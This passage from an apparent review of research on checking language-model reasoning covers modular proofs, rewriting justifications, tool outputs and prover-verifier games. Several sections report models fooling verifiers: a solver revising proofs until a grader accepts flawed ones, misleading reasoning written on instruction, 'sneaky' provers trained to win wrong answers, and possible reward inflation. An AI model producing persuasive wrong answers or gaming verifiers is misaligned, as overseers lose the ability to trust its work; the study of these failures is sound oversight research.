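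Some of the improvement on wrong solutions comes from the program, which finds inherited errors automatically once the model has found their source. In wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 12% to 58% on steps that inherited an error, but only from 61% to 75% on steps that introduced one.

The labels came from OpenAI's o1-preview model, and the researchers found problems with 5 of the 71 error labels they inspected. That rate is too low to explain the larger changes.

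A third possible explanation for the conflict is model strength, since Gemini 1.5 Pro is much older than GPT-5.4 mini. The table partly supports this, because larger models generally lost less accuracy on correct solutions. But GPT-5.4 mini still did worse than the ordinary judge when the calibrator accepted every objection, so a newer model was not enough on its own.

The strongest model, GPT-5.5, may have needed less help. In the First Proof experiment, the calibrator could dismiss an objection only if the original proof contained reasoning that the translation had lost or misstated. The calibrator couldn't overrule GPT-5.5's mathematics, yet precision was as high as the judge's. The module checks also had detailed instructions to ignore gaps that a reader could easily fill, which may have prevented many false alarms.

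The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues assessed whether the final answer was correct. An error in one lemma may not affect the answer, and a model that sees only that lemma can't tell whether it does. Barkallah and colleagues scored errors rather than the final answer, which suits separate checks better. This difference could have contributed to the conflicting results, but neither study tested that.

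### Splitting a proof by length

Translating a proof into modules takes a lot of computation. Cutting it into fixed-length chunks is simpler. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had a verifier examine one chunk at a time and rejected the proof if any check found an error. Smaller chunks revealed more errors, but checking all of them wasted effort on proofs with obvious mistakes.

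In the "progressive" version, the verifier first checks the whole proof. If that passes, it checks each half, then each quarter, stopping once it finds an error. Three rounds require at most seven checks.

On 1,000 graded solutions to IMO-level problems, three rounds with GPT-5-mini reduced false acceptances to 18%, from about 34% with a single check. (The 34% follows from the other rates in the paper.) False rejections rose from 8% to 15%.

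Some of those rejections may have been correct. The researchers reviewed 20 of them and concluded that ten pointed to serious errors that the benchmark's graders had missed, six pointed to minor errors, and four made no sense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 rejections made no sense. The researchers were assessing their own method, but the difference between the models fits the evidence that close checking works better with stronger verifiers.

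They also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the six IMO 2025 problems. The model scored 22 points out of 42 with progressive checks and 17 with repeated checks of the whole proof, and the progressive version used about a quarter fewer tokens. The comparison covers only six problems, and on one of them the model scored lower than it did without verification.

Modules should have an advantage over fixed chunks because a chunk can begin in the middle of an argument, but no one has compared the two directly. The closest variant Barkallah and colleagues tested used one call per step, with the whole solution visible, and did worse than modules. But it also lacked the translation, so we can't attribute the difference only to where they divided the proof.

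### Testing a lemma without its proof

A verifier that reads a module's proof can still find a bad argument convincing. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when one copy of a model writes a proof and another grades it. The solver revises the proof after each objection until the grader accepts it, even though a fatal flaw remains. In one earlier system, the internal grader gave perfect scores to solutions for 28 of 30 difficult problems, and most of those solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grader's prompt, so persuasive writing was not the only cause.

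Their remedy is to extract the claims a proof depends on and discard the surrounding argument. New copies of the model then try to prove each claim and its negation as separate problems. In the IMO example, one copy would try to prove that if S never contains both a number and its negative, then its nonzero members all have the same sign. Another would try to disprove this and might find the counterexample {1, −2}, which would show that the solver needed a different approach.

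Block verification checks whether a particular proof establishes a lemma, while this method checks whether the lemma is true, without showing the model the proof. It therefore can't detect a bad proof of a true lemma, but the proof can't mislead the model either. The model has to work out whether each claim is true from scratch, which can be much harder than checking an existing proof.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the complete system scored 87.6% on 30 difficult olympiad-style problems, at an average of about $9 per problem. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 85.7%, compared with 23.8% for a single attempt. The system also solves, grades and revises repeatedly, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from testing the lemmas separately.

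## Is rewording enough, or must a rewrite add information?

Rewording a response without changing its content has rarely made verification easier and has sometimes hidden errors. Rewrites have worked more reliably when they also gave the verifier new information, such as a warning that another attempt at the problem reached a different result. A rewrite can also add information without using an outside source. Modular proofs, for example, can help by stating premises that the original argument left out.

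Most of the direct evidence comes from *Justified or Just Convincing?*, by Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), who tested several kinds of rewrite on the same answers. Their successful rewrites also involved an extra check of each answer, so presentation may not explain the improvement.

### Balanced verifiability

A justification is the reasoning or explanation that a model shows with its final answer. Zhu and colleagues measure how well it lets a rater, who can be a person or a model, tell whether the answer is correct. The rater gives one verdict on the answer alone and another after reading the justification. The answers then fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is correct and whether the first verdict was right. Balanced verifiability is the rater's accuracy with the justification, averaged equally over the groups:

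balanced verifiability = ¼ × (accuracy on correct answers first accepted + accuracy on correct answers first rejected + accuracy on wrong answers first rejected + accuracy on wrong answers first accepted)

Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are correct. One rater accepts every answer after reading its justification, and another tries to distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

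| Answer | Verdict without justification | Number of answers | First rater right with justification | Second rater right with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 800 | 800 (100%) | 760 (95%) |
| Correct | Rejects | 100 | 100 (100%) | 72 (72%) |
| Wrong | Rejects | 60 | 0 (0%) | 48 (80%) |
| Wrong | Accepts | 40 | 0 (0%) | 20 (50%) |
| All | | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

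Both raters are right 90% of the time, but the first scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 0.74. The last group contains the hardest wrong answers, which the rater accepts even before seeing an argument for them. It makes up 4% of the answers here but a quarter of the score.

A rater that ignores the justification and repeats its first verdict also scores 0.5, however accurate it is, because it gets every item right in two groups and every item wrong in the other two. The score therefore reflects what the justification contributes more than how good the rater is.

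### The raters and the human study

The raters in the main experiments were three small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before judging an answer without its justification, but had to reply "Yes" or "No" immediately when the justification was included.

This difference makes the results harder to interpret. If a rater rejects a wrong answer and then accepts it after reading the justification, the justification may have misled it, or the rater may have needed to reason before giving a verdict. A verifier that reasons before every verdict could behave quite differently.

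Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it came closest to human judgments in a small study. They recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test and gave each 16 answers to problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Half the answers came with justifications. The students had about three minutes for each answer and couldn't use calculators or scratch paper.

The three models agreed moderately well with the students. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 without justifications and 0.50 with them.

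The students were 83.6% accurate without justifications and 80.9% accurate with them. Each figure is based on about 150 judgments, so the difference is only about four judgments. The justifications did not appear to help, but the difference is too small to establish that they did harm.

The models' accuracy rose much more, from 55% to 85%, but the 55% is low largely because the researchers chose the 40 answers so that the models' immediate verdicts without a justification were right about half the time. When the models could reason before both verdicts, the justifications raised their accuracy only from 85% to 91%.

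The students saw only original justifications, so the study doesn't show whether any of the rewrites would have helped them.

### Does a more accurate model write more verifiable answers?

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, and MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge. The table gives each model's accuracy and balanced verifiability in mathematics.

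| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K verifiability | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

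More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. On GSM8K, raters caught 7% of DeepSeek-V3's hardest wrong answers, compared with 60% of Llama3.1-8B's.

The pattern has exceptions. Llama4-Maverick was far more accurate than the three weakest models on MATH500 and also had the highest verifiability. Size can't fully explain the pattern either, because the Qwen3 model that Zhu and colleagues tested and grouped with the frontier models has only eight billion parameters.

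A strong model's few errors are also likely to be on hard questions, where they would be difficult to spot however the model wrote them. Separating answers by the rater's first verdict controls for this only roughly. Zhou and colleagues had likewise found that verifiers miss errors more often when strong models make them.

Faulty reference answers could have a large effect too. Suppose 1% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and a model is marked right on 98% of the problems. If the model solved the mislabelled problems correctly, they would account for half of its supposed errors. A rater that correctly accepted those answers would lose points.

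The researchers also followed two models through training. The table shows Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K.

| Stage of training | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Hardest wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| After fine-tuning on example responses | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 |

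Preference training makes a model more likely to write the kind of response that judges favoured in pairwise comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. This is plausible, but the model also got many more questions right after preference training, so the remaining errors may have been harder to catch. Isolating the effect of fluency would require giving raters the same wrong answer with two justifications that contain the same error but differ in fluency.

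Between the first and last stages of training, verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 for both models on all four benchmarks tested, so the paper's conclusion that it changed little is somewhat too pessimistic. In every case, raters became better at recognising correct answers, but also more likely to accept a wrong answer that they had rejected before reading the justification. Training therefore seems to have made justifications more informative about correct answers and more persuasive about some wrong ones.

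### Rewording without new information

In the rewriting experiments, Tulu3.1-8B rewrote justifications by three models without changing the final answers. It used three styles. "Structured" put the reasoning into numbered steps, "professional" made the wording formal and consistent, and "simplified" removed repetition and filler.

The researchers also tried two methods that add information. In one of these, reflect-and-rephrase, Tulu compared the response with others to the same question and analysed where they disagreed. It then rewrote the justification to expose possible errors and express doubtful steps tentatively. The prompt included an instruction not to write a persuasive proof.

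In oracle-rephrase, Tulu extracted the justification's claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each was correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Tulu then added a visible note after each claim that Claude had flagged. ("Oracle" is a generous name, since Claude can also be wrong.)

The table shows the smallest and largest change in balanced verifiability across the three models that wrote the original justifications.

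| Rewrite | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Formal wording | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Simplification | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other responses | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
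| Fact-checking notes | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

All three styles lowered the score on GSM8K for every model. Formal wording did so mostly by making raters miss more errors. For Llama3.1-8B, raters caught 38% of the hardest wrong answers, down from 56%, while their accuracy on correct answers barely changed.

Simplification also made raters worse at recognising correct answers that they had doubted at first. For Llama3.1-8B, they recognised 67% of these answers, down from 81%. The simplified versions had probably lost explanations that the raters needed. Summaries carry the same risk, even when the instructions say to keep every step, as they did here.

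Stylistic rewrites did better on MMLU. None of them lowered the score there, and for Llama3.1-8B simplification helped slightly more than comparison with other responses did. Rewording can therefore be useful, but the same instructions can help on one benchmark and hurt on another.

Small changes in these scores deserve little weight. The final version of Tulu3.1-8B has a balanced verifiability of 0.839, 0.788 or 0.757 on GSM8K, depending on the experiment. That spread is as large as the biggest effects of rewriting. Comparisons within one experiment should be steadier, but the paper gives no margins of error for them. An eight-billion-parameter model did all the rewriting, and a better writer might have produced clearer versions with fewer accidental changes.

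Choosing among a model's existing responses was no more reliable. When the researchers took the shortest of five responses to each MATH500 problem, verifiability fell by 0.104 for Tulu3.1-8B but rose by 0.051 for OLMo2-7B.

### When comparison and fact checks help

Comparing responses helped in mathematics for all three models, mostly by exposing errors. On GSM8K, raters caught 61% of Tulu's hardest wrong answers after the rewrite, up from 42%. But for Llama3.1-8B on MATH500, raters recognised fewer correct answers after the rewrite, probably because it cast doubt on some of them.

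*VeriHarness* (2026), on checking the work of AI agents, suggests that seeing several attempts at the same task helps a verifier because the attempts can produce conflicting values, which give it a specific discrepancy to investigate. If one solution multiplies 12 by 15 and another multiplies 12 by 16, the verifier can check the problem to see which number is correct.

Comparing attempts works only if they make different mistakes. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the comparison made raters worse at catching the hardest wrong answers for all three models. For Tulu, the share they caught fell from 42% to about 20%. If several responses repeat the same misconception, their agreement makes it look better supported.

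*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar problem with questions about medical images. When a model had checked its own wrong answer and accepted it, researchers hid the answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79% of cases, the new answer was compatible with the original error. A second attempt by the same model may therefore add little independent evidence.

Fact-checking notes avoid some of this because a stronger model, Claude, writes them. They raised the score for every model on both factual benchmarks. On MMLU, raters caught 51% of Llama3.1-8B's hardest wrong answers with the notes and 29% without them. The raters still missed about half, either because Claude failed to flag the crucial claims or because they didn't give its notes enough weight.

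### Hedged wording

A justification that sounds uncertain could warn a rater about a possible error. To test this, Zhu and colleagues ranked responses by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to express doubt. They used three measures of confidence: the probability of the words in the response, the model's own rating, and the probability the model gave to "True" when asked if its answer was correct.

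When the share of hedged responses was varied from none to all, the best results usually came from hedging all of them or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. If a model's confidence were a good guide to its errors, hedging only some of the responses should have worked best.

Hedging every answer doesn't help a rater identify the wrong ones. It mainly makes the rater more suspicious, so if the rater catches more errors, it also rejects more correct answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* provides figures for a rough check. When GPT-4's factual answers included uncertain phrases, the average of GPT-4o's judging accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones fell from 87% to 81%. The same average fell for three of the other four judges and rose by about three points for Llama-3-70B.

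The same study asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. Hedging only the incorrect response made them more accurate, and hedging only the correct one made them less accurate. Llama-3-8B chose correctly 77% of the time when neither was hedged, 94% when only the incorrect one was, and 47% when only the correct one was. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93%, 96% and 88%.

Reflect-and-rephrase also uses tentative wording, but bases it on disagreements with other responses. In mathematics, those disagreements were a better sign of errors than the model's confidence. The two methods produce similar language but different results, which is good evidence that the information behind a hedge matters more than its wording.

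### Rewording a claim while the evidence stays the same

Checking a claim against a table or figure gives a cleaner test of wording, because the evidence can stay the same while the claim changes. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that read both text and images. Each claim from a scientific paper came with a table or figure that supported it and an altered one that refuted it. A model got credit for a claim only if it got both verdicts right.

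The researchers used seven kinds of rewrite, from correcting grammar to inserting a single word such as "noteworthy". Of the 77 combinations of model and rewrite, four significantly lowered accuracy, one significantly raised it, and the other 72 had no significant effect. A more cautious tone reduced Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 61.0% to 55.7% and InternVL3-8B's from 20.8% to 13.5%. Making the text more fluent raised Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy from 35.3% to 40.1%.

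Cautious wording made the models more likely to judge claims supported. Wu and colleagues ran every model ten times on each claim and recorded how often it gave that verdict. With a cautious tone, this share rose for refuted claims in all 11 models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. It also rose for supported claims, so the models became more lenient rather than more accurate. Accuracy changed little because most models gave nearly the same verdict in all ten runs, and a small shift rarely changed the majority. The researchers note that wording could matter more on difficult cases, where a model's verdicts are evenly split.

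This leniency may not contradict the study in which uncertain phrases made GPT-4o reject more answers, because the phrases differ in meaning. "I'm not sure, but" expresses doubt about an answer, whereas "approximately 46.6%" is a weaker claim that is easier to support. Some of the rewrites may therefore have changed the content. Four annotators, all co-authors of the paper, judged that about 82% of a sample of rewrites preserved the meaning, though they often disagreed about which ones did not. The shift in verdicts remained when the researchers removed rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons.

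### Adding facts that a verifier can't see

When a model uses a tool such as a search program, a verifier often has to check the model's answer against the text the tool returned. If that text leaves out an important fact, rewording the answer won't help.

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 returned the message "Found 20 document(s)". The archive contained 4,772 matching documents, but the tool could return only 20. An agent that reported a total of 20 would be wrong, yet its answer would agree with everything the verifier could see.

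Jeffries wrote false answers to 40 such cases and had three verifiers judge each answer twice, first with the original tool output and then with a version of that output that disclosed the missing details. The answer stayed the same. The table shows how many of the 30 verdicts in each group were false acceptances.

| What the original output left out or misstated | Original output | Repaired output |
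|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 30 | 0 |
| How many results existed in total | 30 | 0 |
| Whether a page number was an estimate | 30 | 0 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 18 | 14 |

The repaired output reversed all 90 verdicts in the first three groups. The fourth repair, which changed a number such as "1064" to "doc:1064", was less explicit. It showed that the number identified a document, but not that the user needed the number of a page scan, which the output didn't contain. Verifiers still had to infer that the agent had supplied the wrong kind of number.

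Some of the repaired outputs also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent from the document. These could have contributed to the rejections. A separate control added verified facts to the original output and varied what the verifiers had to judge. It used 46 false answers that agents had actually written and collected two verdicts on each.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with tool output only | Accepted with added facts |
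|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers needed both the missing facts and to be asked the right question, because when they were asked whether the tool output supported an answer, they could reasonably ignore facts from elsewhere.

The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to other systems, because Jeffries selected cases with known defects from a single archive. Both tests used only false answers, so they can't show whether the extra facts would lead verifiers to reject correct ones. But general suspicion probably doesn't explain the reversals, because the added text often contradicted the false answer outright.

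### Better presentation or an extra check?

Reflect-and-rephrase and oracle-rephrase both check the answer before rewriting it. The rater then reads both the findings of that check and the new wording, and either could have caused the improvement.

To separate the effect of rewording from the effect of added information, researchers would need to give raters four versions of each response: the original, a reworded version, a reworded version with the findings built in, and the original with the findings attached. Zhu and colleagues tested versions like the first three but not the last. They also did not compare reflect-and-rephrase with a simple majority vote over the same responses, which would also reveal disagreement.

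The closest test of the missing version is in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, by Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025). A judge chose between two long factual answers, one of which contained deliberate errors. The system looked up individual claims on the web and gave the results to the judge without rewriting the answers. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the right answer 63% of the time without the fact checks and 81% of the time with them.

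A more detailed prompt, which had GPT-4o write its own answer for comparison, raised its accuracy to 78% without fact checks. Adding fact checks raised it only to 80%. A judge may therefore get much of the benefit of outside checking by doing more work itself. The raters in the rewriting experiments could not do this, because they had to give their verdict immediately. Findeis and colleagues also found that their tools, which included code execution for mathematics and programming, did not help in every case.

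The extra check doesn't need a stronger model or an outside source. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model look for possible errors in a solution and its parts. The same model then judged, in separate calls, whether each proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

Judging a specific error was easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b's chance of ranking a bad case as more suspicious than a good one rose from 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to 0.90 when it judged specific errors. Nie and colleagues also compared the full method with a vote among repeated judgments of the whole solution. With false rejections limited to 5%, the full method rejected 58% of the wrong solutions and the vote rejected 36%.

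These proofs kept their original wording, so the gain came from the search for errors and the focused question that followed. A developer who already has fact-checking notes or a list of possible errors can give them to the verifier with the original response. This is simpler than rewriting the response and can't introduce mistakes into it. Rewriting would be worthwhile only if it made the findings easier to use, and none of these experiments tested that.

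### Why modular proofs can still help

Modular proofs may be less of an exception than they seem. Translating a proof into modules can help a verifier without bringing in outside facts, but the translation often states premises that the original left implicit, so the verifier no longer has to notice that they are missing.

Suppose a solution goes from x² = 5x to x = 5. Dividing both sides by x is valid only if x isn't zero, and this condition is missing from the solution. A careful rewrite would have to add "x is not zero" as a premise. The verifier could then look for support for that premise, find none, and reject the step.

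In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) tested this idea with a method that rewrites a solution as a series of small changes to a list of established facts. Each change needs a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem to justify it. They predicted that the format would help verifiers find hidden premises and invented citations, but not arithmetic errors, which are just as visible in ordinary prose.

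The results on 95 deliberately flawed proofs matched the prediction. Judges using the new format caught 91% of the hidden premises, compared with 63% for judges that read the whole proof in its usual form. They also caught every invented citation, while the other judges caught 90%. The format made no difference for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems.

This test also changed more than presentation, because separate specialised judges examined each step of the rewritten proofs. But extra checking alone should have helped with arithmetic errors too. The gain was largest for hidden premises, which suggests that stating them explicitly mattered. All 95 proofs were flawed, so the test doesn't measure false rejections.

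The same reasoning may explain why numbered steps failed on GSM8K, even though Tulu was prompted to state any steps the original had skipped. GSM8K's grade-school word problems have solutions with few hidden premises and many simple calculations. The raters also gave a single immediate verdict on the whole response, so they couldn't check the steps one at a time. On the harder MATH500 problems, whose solutions probably leave more unstated, numbered steps raised verifiability for two of the three models, though by no more than 0.030.

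## Can models be trained to write answers that a weaker verifier can check?

Training can make a model's solutions easier for a weaker verifier to check. In a 2024 experiment on grade-school mathematics, this training also kept the solutions easy for people to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. Two methods from 2026 avoid most of this loss in accuracy, though there is less evidence that they make solutions easier to check.

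Training gives a model feedback that a rewriting prompt doesn't. A prompt can ask for clear steps, but the model gets no signal about whether they helped. In training, the model writes many solutions, and a second model's response to each one can affect the reward.

### Why rewarding correct answers isn't enough

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it is clear, cryptic or irrelevant. Training then improves the reasoning only if better reasoning helps the model reach the answer. (Preference training has a different problem: it may have made wrong answers more convincing in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.)

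Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such rewards in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 reasoning tasks and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after.

The first, causal importance, is how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer at each point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability barely changes, the model had effectively chosen its answer before it started to reason.

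The second, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning leads to a single answer without the question. The researchers deleted the final answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o mini to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. In the problem about 7²⁰²⁶, "the last digit is the same as that of 7 × 7" would probably pass, but "find the repeating pattern and use the remainder" would not, because it describes a plan without carrying it out.

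Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix manipulation task, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning, so they also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, answering directly was about five points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, reasoning first was 18 points more accurate. Training therefore seems to preserve informative reasoning mainly on tasks that require it.

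Both of the researchers' remedies worked. For eight tasks with very low scores, they fine-tuned the model on explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. Sufficiency after reinforcement learning was about 0.65 with 64 explanations and 0.75 with 512, compared with less than 0.1 without any, and accuracy also improved. The other remedy was to add the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer, which made the reasoning more sufficient without reducing accuracy. A model could inflate this score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question.

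Sufficiency is a lenient standard because reasoning can lead GPT-4o mini to an answer while leaving out steps or containing a mistake. GPT-4o mini is also stronger than the model that wrote the reasoning, so the results don't show whether a weaker verifier could follow it.

### Measuring how well other models follow the reasoning

Two other studies gave one model's reasoning to another and measured how well the second model could use it. They are *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), and *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, by Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026). The table compares their main measures with sufficiency.

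| Measure | What the second model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (Yu and colleagues) | The reasoning without its final answer, with and without the question | It gives the same answer both times |
| Transfer utility (Roytburg and colleagues) | The question and the first part of a successful chain of thought | It reaches the correct answer |
| Verifiability (Aggarwal and colleagues) | The question and another model's reasoning | It reaches the other model's answer, right or wrong |

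None of these measures asks the second model to accept or reject a solution, so none gives a false acceptance or false rejection rate.

Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models. They cut each one at many points and asked two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to finish the problem from there. Transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy across all the cuts. A solution that sets out useful steps early scores higher than one that leaves the small model stuck until the end.

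Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most capable models are among the least legible, but the pattern has large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, and ranked 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first and third for transfer utility. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation calculated from the models' overall ranks is only about −0.17.

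Length had a stronger relationship with transfer utility, at +0.68. OpenReasoning-32B, which came second, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, while Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 and came seventh. Longer reasoning may help a weak model by leaving it fewer steps to fill in, though it can contain more distractions for a verifier.

The researchers then tested whether transfer utility predicts how well weak models verify complete solutions. Some wrong solutions contained the mistakes of the model that wrote them, and others contained an error that a larger model had inserted. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini's rejections were much more likely to be correct when a model with high transfer utility wrote the solutions, with a correlation of about 0.9 for both kinds of mistake. Phi-3-Mini also caught more of these models' wrong solutions, though that relationship was weaker.

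Results were weaker on other subjects. On law-school logic puzzles with inserted errors, transfer utility predicted whether Phi-3-Mini's rejections were justified but not how many errors it caught. On graduate-level science questions, transfer utility had no useful relationship with verification once the researchers accounted for length. A small model may follow a scientific argument without knowing whether its premises are true. The results are also correlations among about a dozen models, so they don't show that training a model for transfer utility would make its solutions easier to verify.

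Aggarwal and colleagues tested 28 pairs of models. The receiving model reached the sending model's answer 97% of the time on GSM8K and 81% of the time on a commonsense benchmark. The researchers also told the senders to write misleading reasoning. This reasoning changed 49% of the answers that receivers had got right on their own on GSM8K, and 30% on the commonsense benchmark.

In these results, misleading reasoning did the most damage on the benchmarks where receivers followed reasoning most reliably. "Verifiability" in this sense is therefore close to persuasiveness, and a useful verifier must also reject bad arguments.

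Aggarwal and colleagues report that a model's own accuracy poorly predicts these effects. Phi4-Reasoning, which was trained to reason well, wrote the most misleading arguments. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the least misleading ones, partly because it often didn't follow the instruction and gave correct reasoning instead.

### The original prover-verifier game

A prover-verifier game trains a verifier against a prover that may try to fool it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced these games for neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, drawing on interactive proofs from computer science.

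The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the prover sends it a message. The verifier's training rewards it for the right answer, while the prover's training rewards it whenever the verifier says "yes", even if the right answer is "no". The players' interests therefore agree when the answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". The goal is a verifier with two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the answer is "yes", some prover can always convince the verifier.
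- **Soundness:** if the answer is "no", no prover can convince the verifier.

A verifier that accepts every answer is complete but not sound, and one that rejects every answer is sound but not complete. A verifier with both properties accepts any correct answer when given a good enough argument, and never accepts an incorrect one, whatever the argument.

One experiment used a small image containing a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so the prover sent it a location to examine. This was useful because the verifier could check what was there. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus when there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier examined it and output "no".

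The outcome of the game depends on which player chooses its strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, including signs that the prover is lying, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier first commits to accepting only good evidence, the prover does best by supplying that evidence whenever it exists. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier moves first, before seeing the problem, the game is at equilibrium (neither player can do better by changing strategy) exactly when the verification method is complete and sound. The proof assumes that such a method is available to the players.

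To test soundness, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier from the image game still accepted every true claim and rejected nearly every false one. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim, because its training had never required it to check the prover's advice.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to written mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The prover had to solve a grade-school problem and explain the solution, and the verifier scored how likely the solution was to be correct. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

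They also adapted the definitions. Completeness now required the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept every solution. Soundness required the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same type. Since no real model would meet these standards perfectly, the researchers aimed for a high acceptance rate on correct solutions and a low rate on deliberately misleading ones.

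Each round of training had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
2. They then trained the prover against this verifier. A prompt assigned it one of two roles for each problem. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

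Both models restarted from their original state in the next round, but the verifier's examples now included the latest deceptive solutions. A trick that had worked in one round was therefore less likely to work in the next.

The reward that worked best compared each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution with a below-average score earned −1. Any other solution earned the difference between its score and the average if it suited the prover's role, or minus that difference if it didn't. The table shows the rewards for four invented solutions with an average score of 1.

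| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Kirchner and colleagues proved that their version of the game also reaches equilibrium exactly when it is complete and sound. But the theorem requires every solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. The training reward breaks this rule because, in the helpful column, the unconvincing correct solution earns −1 and the convincing wrong one earns −0.5.

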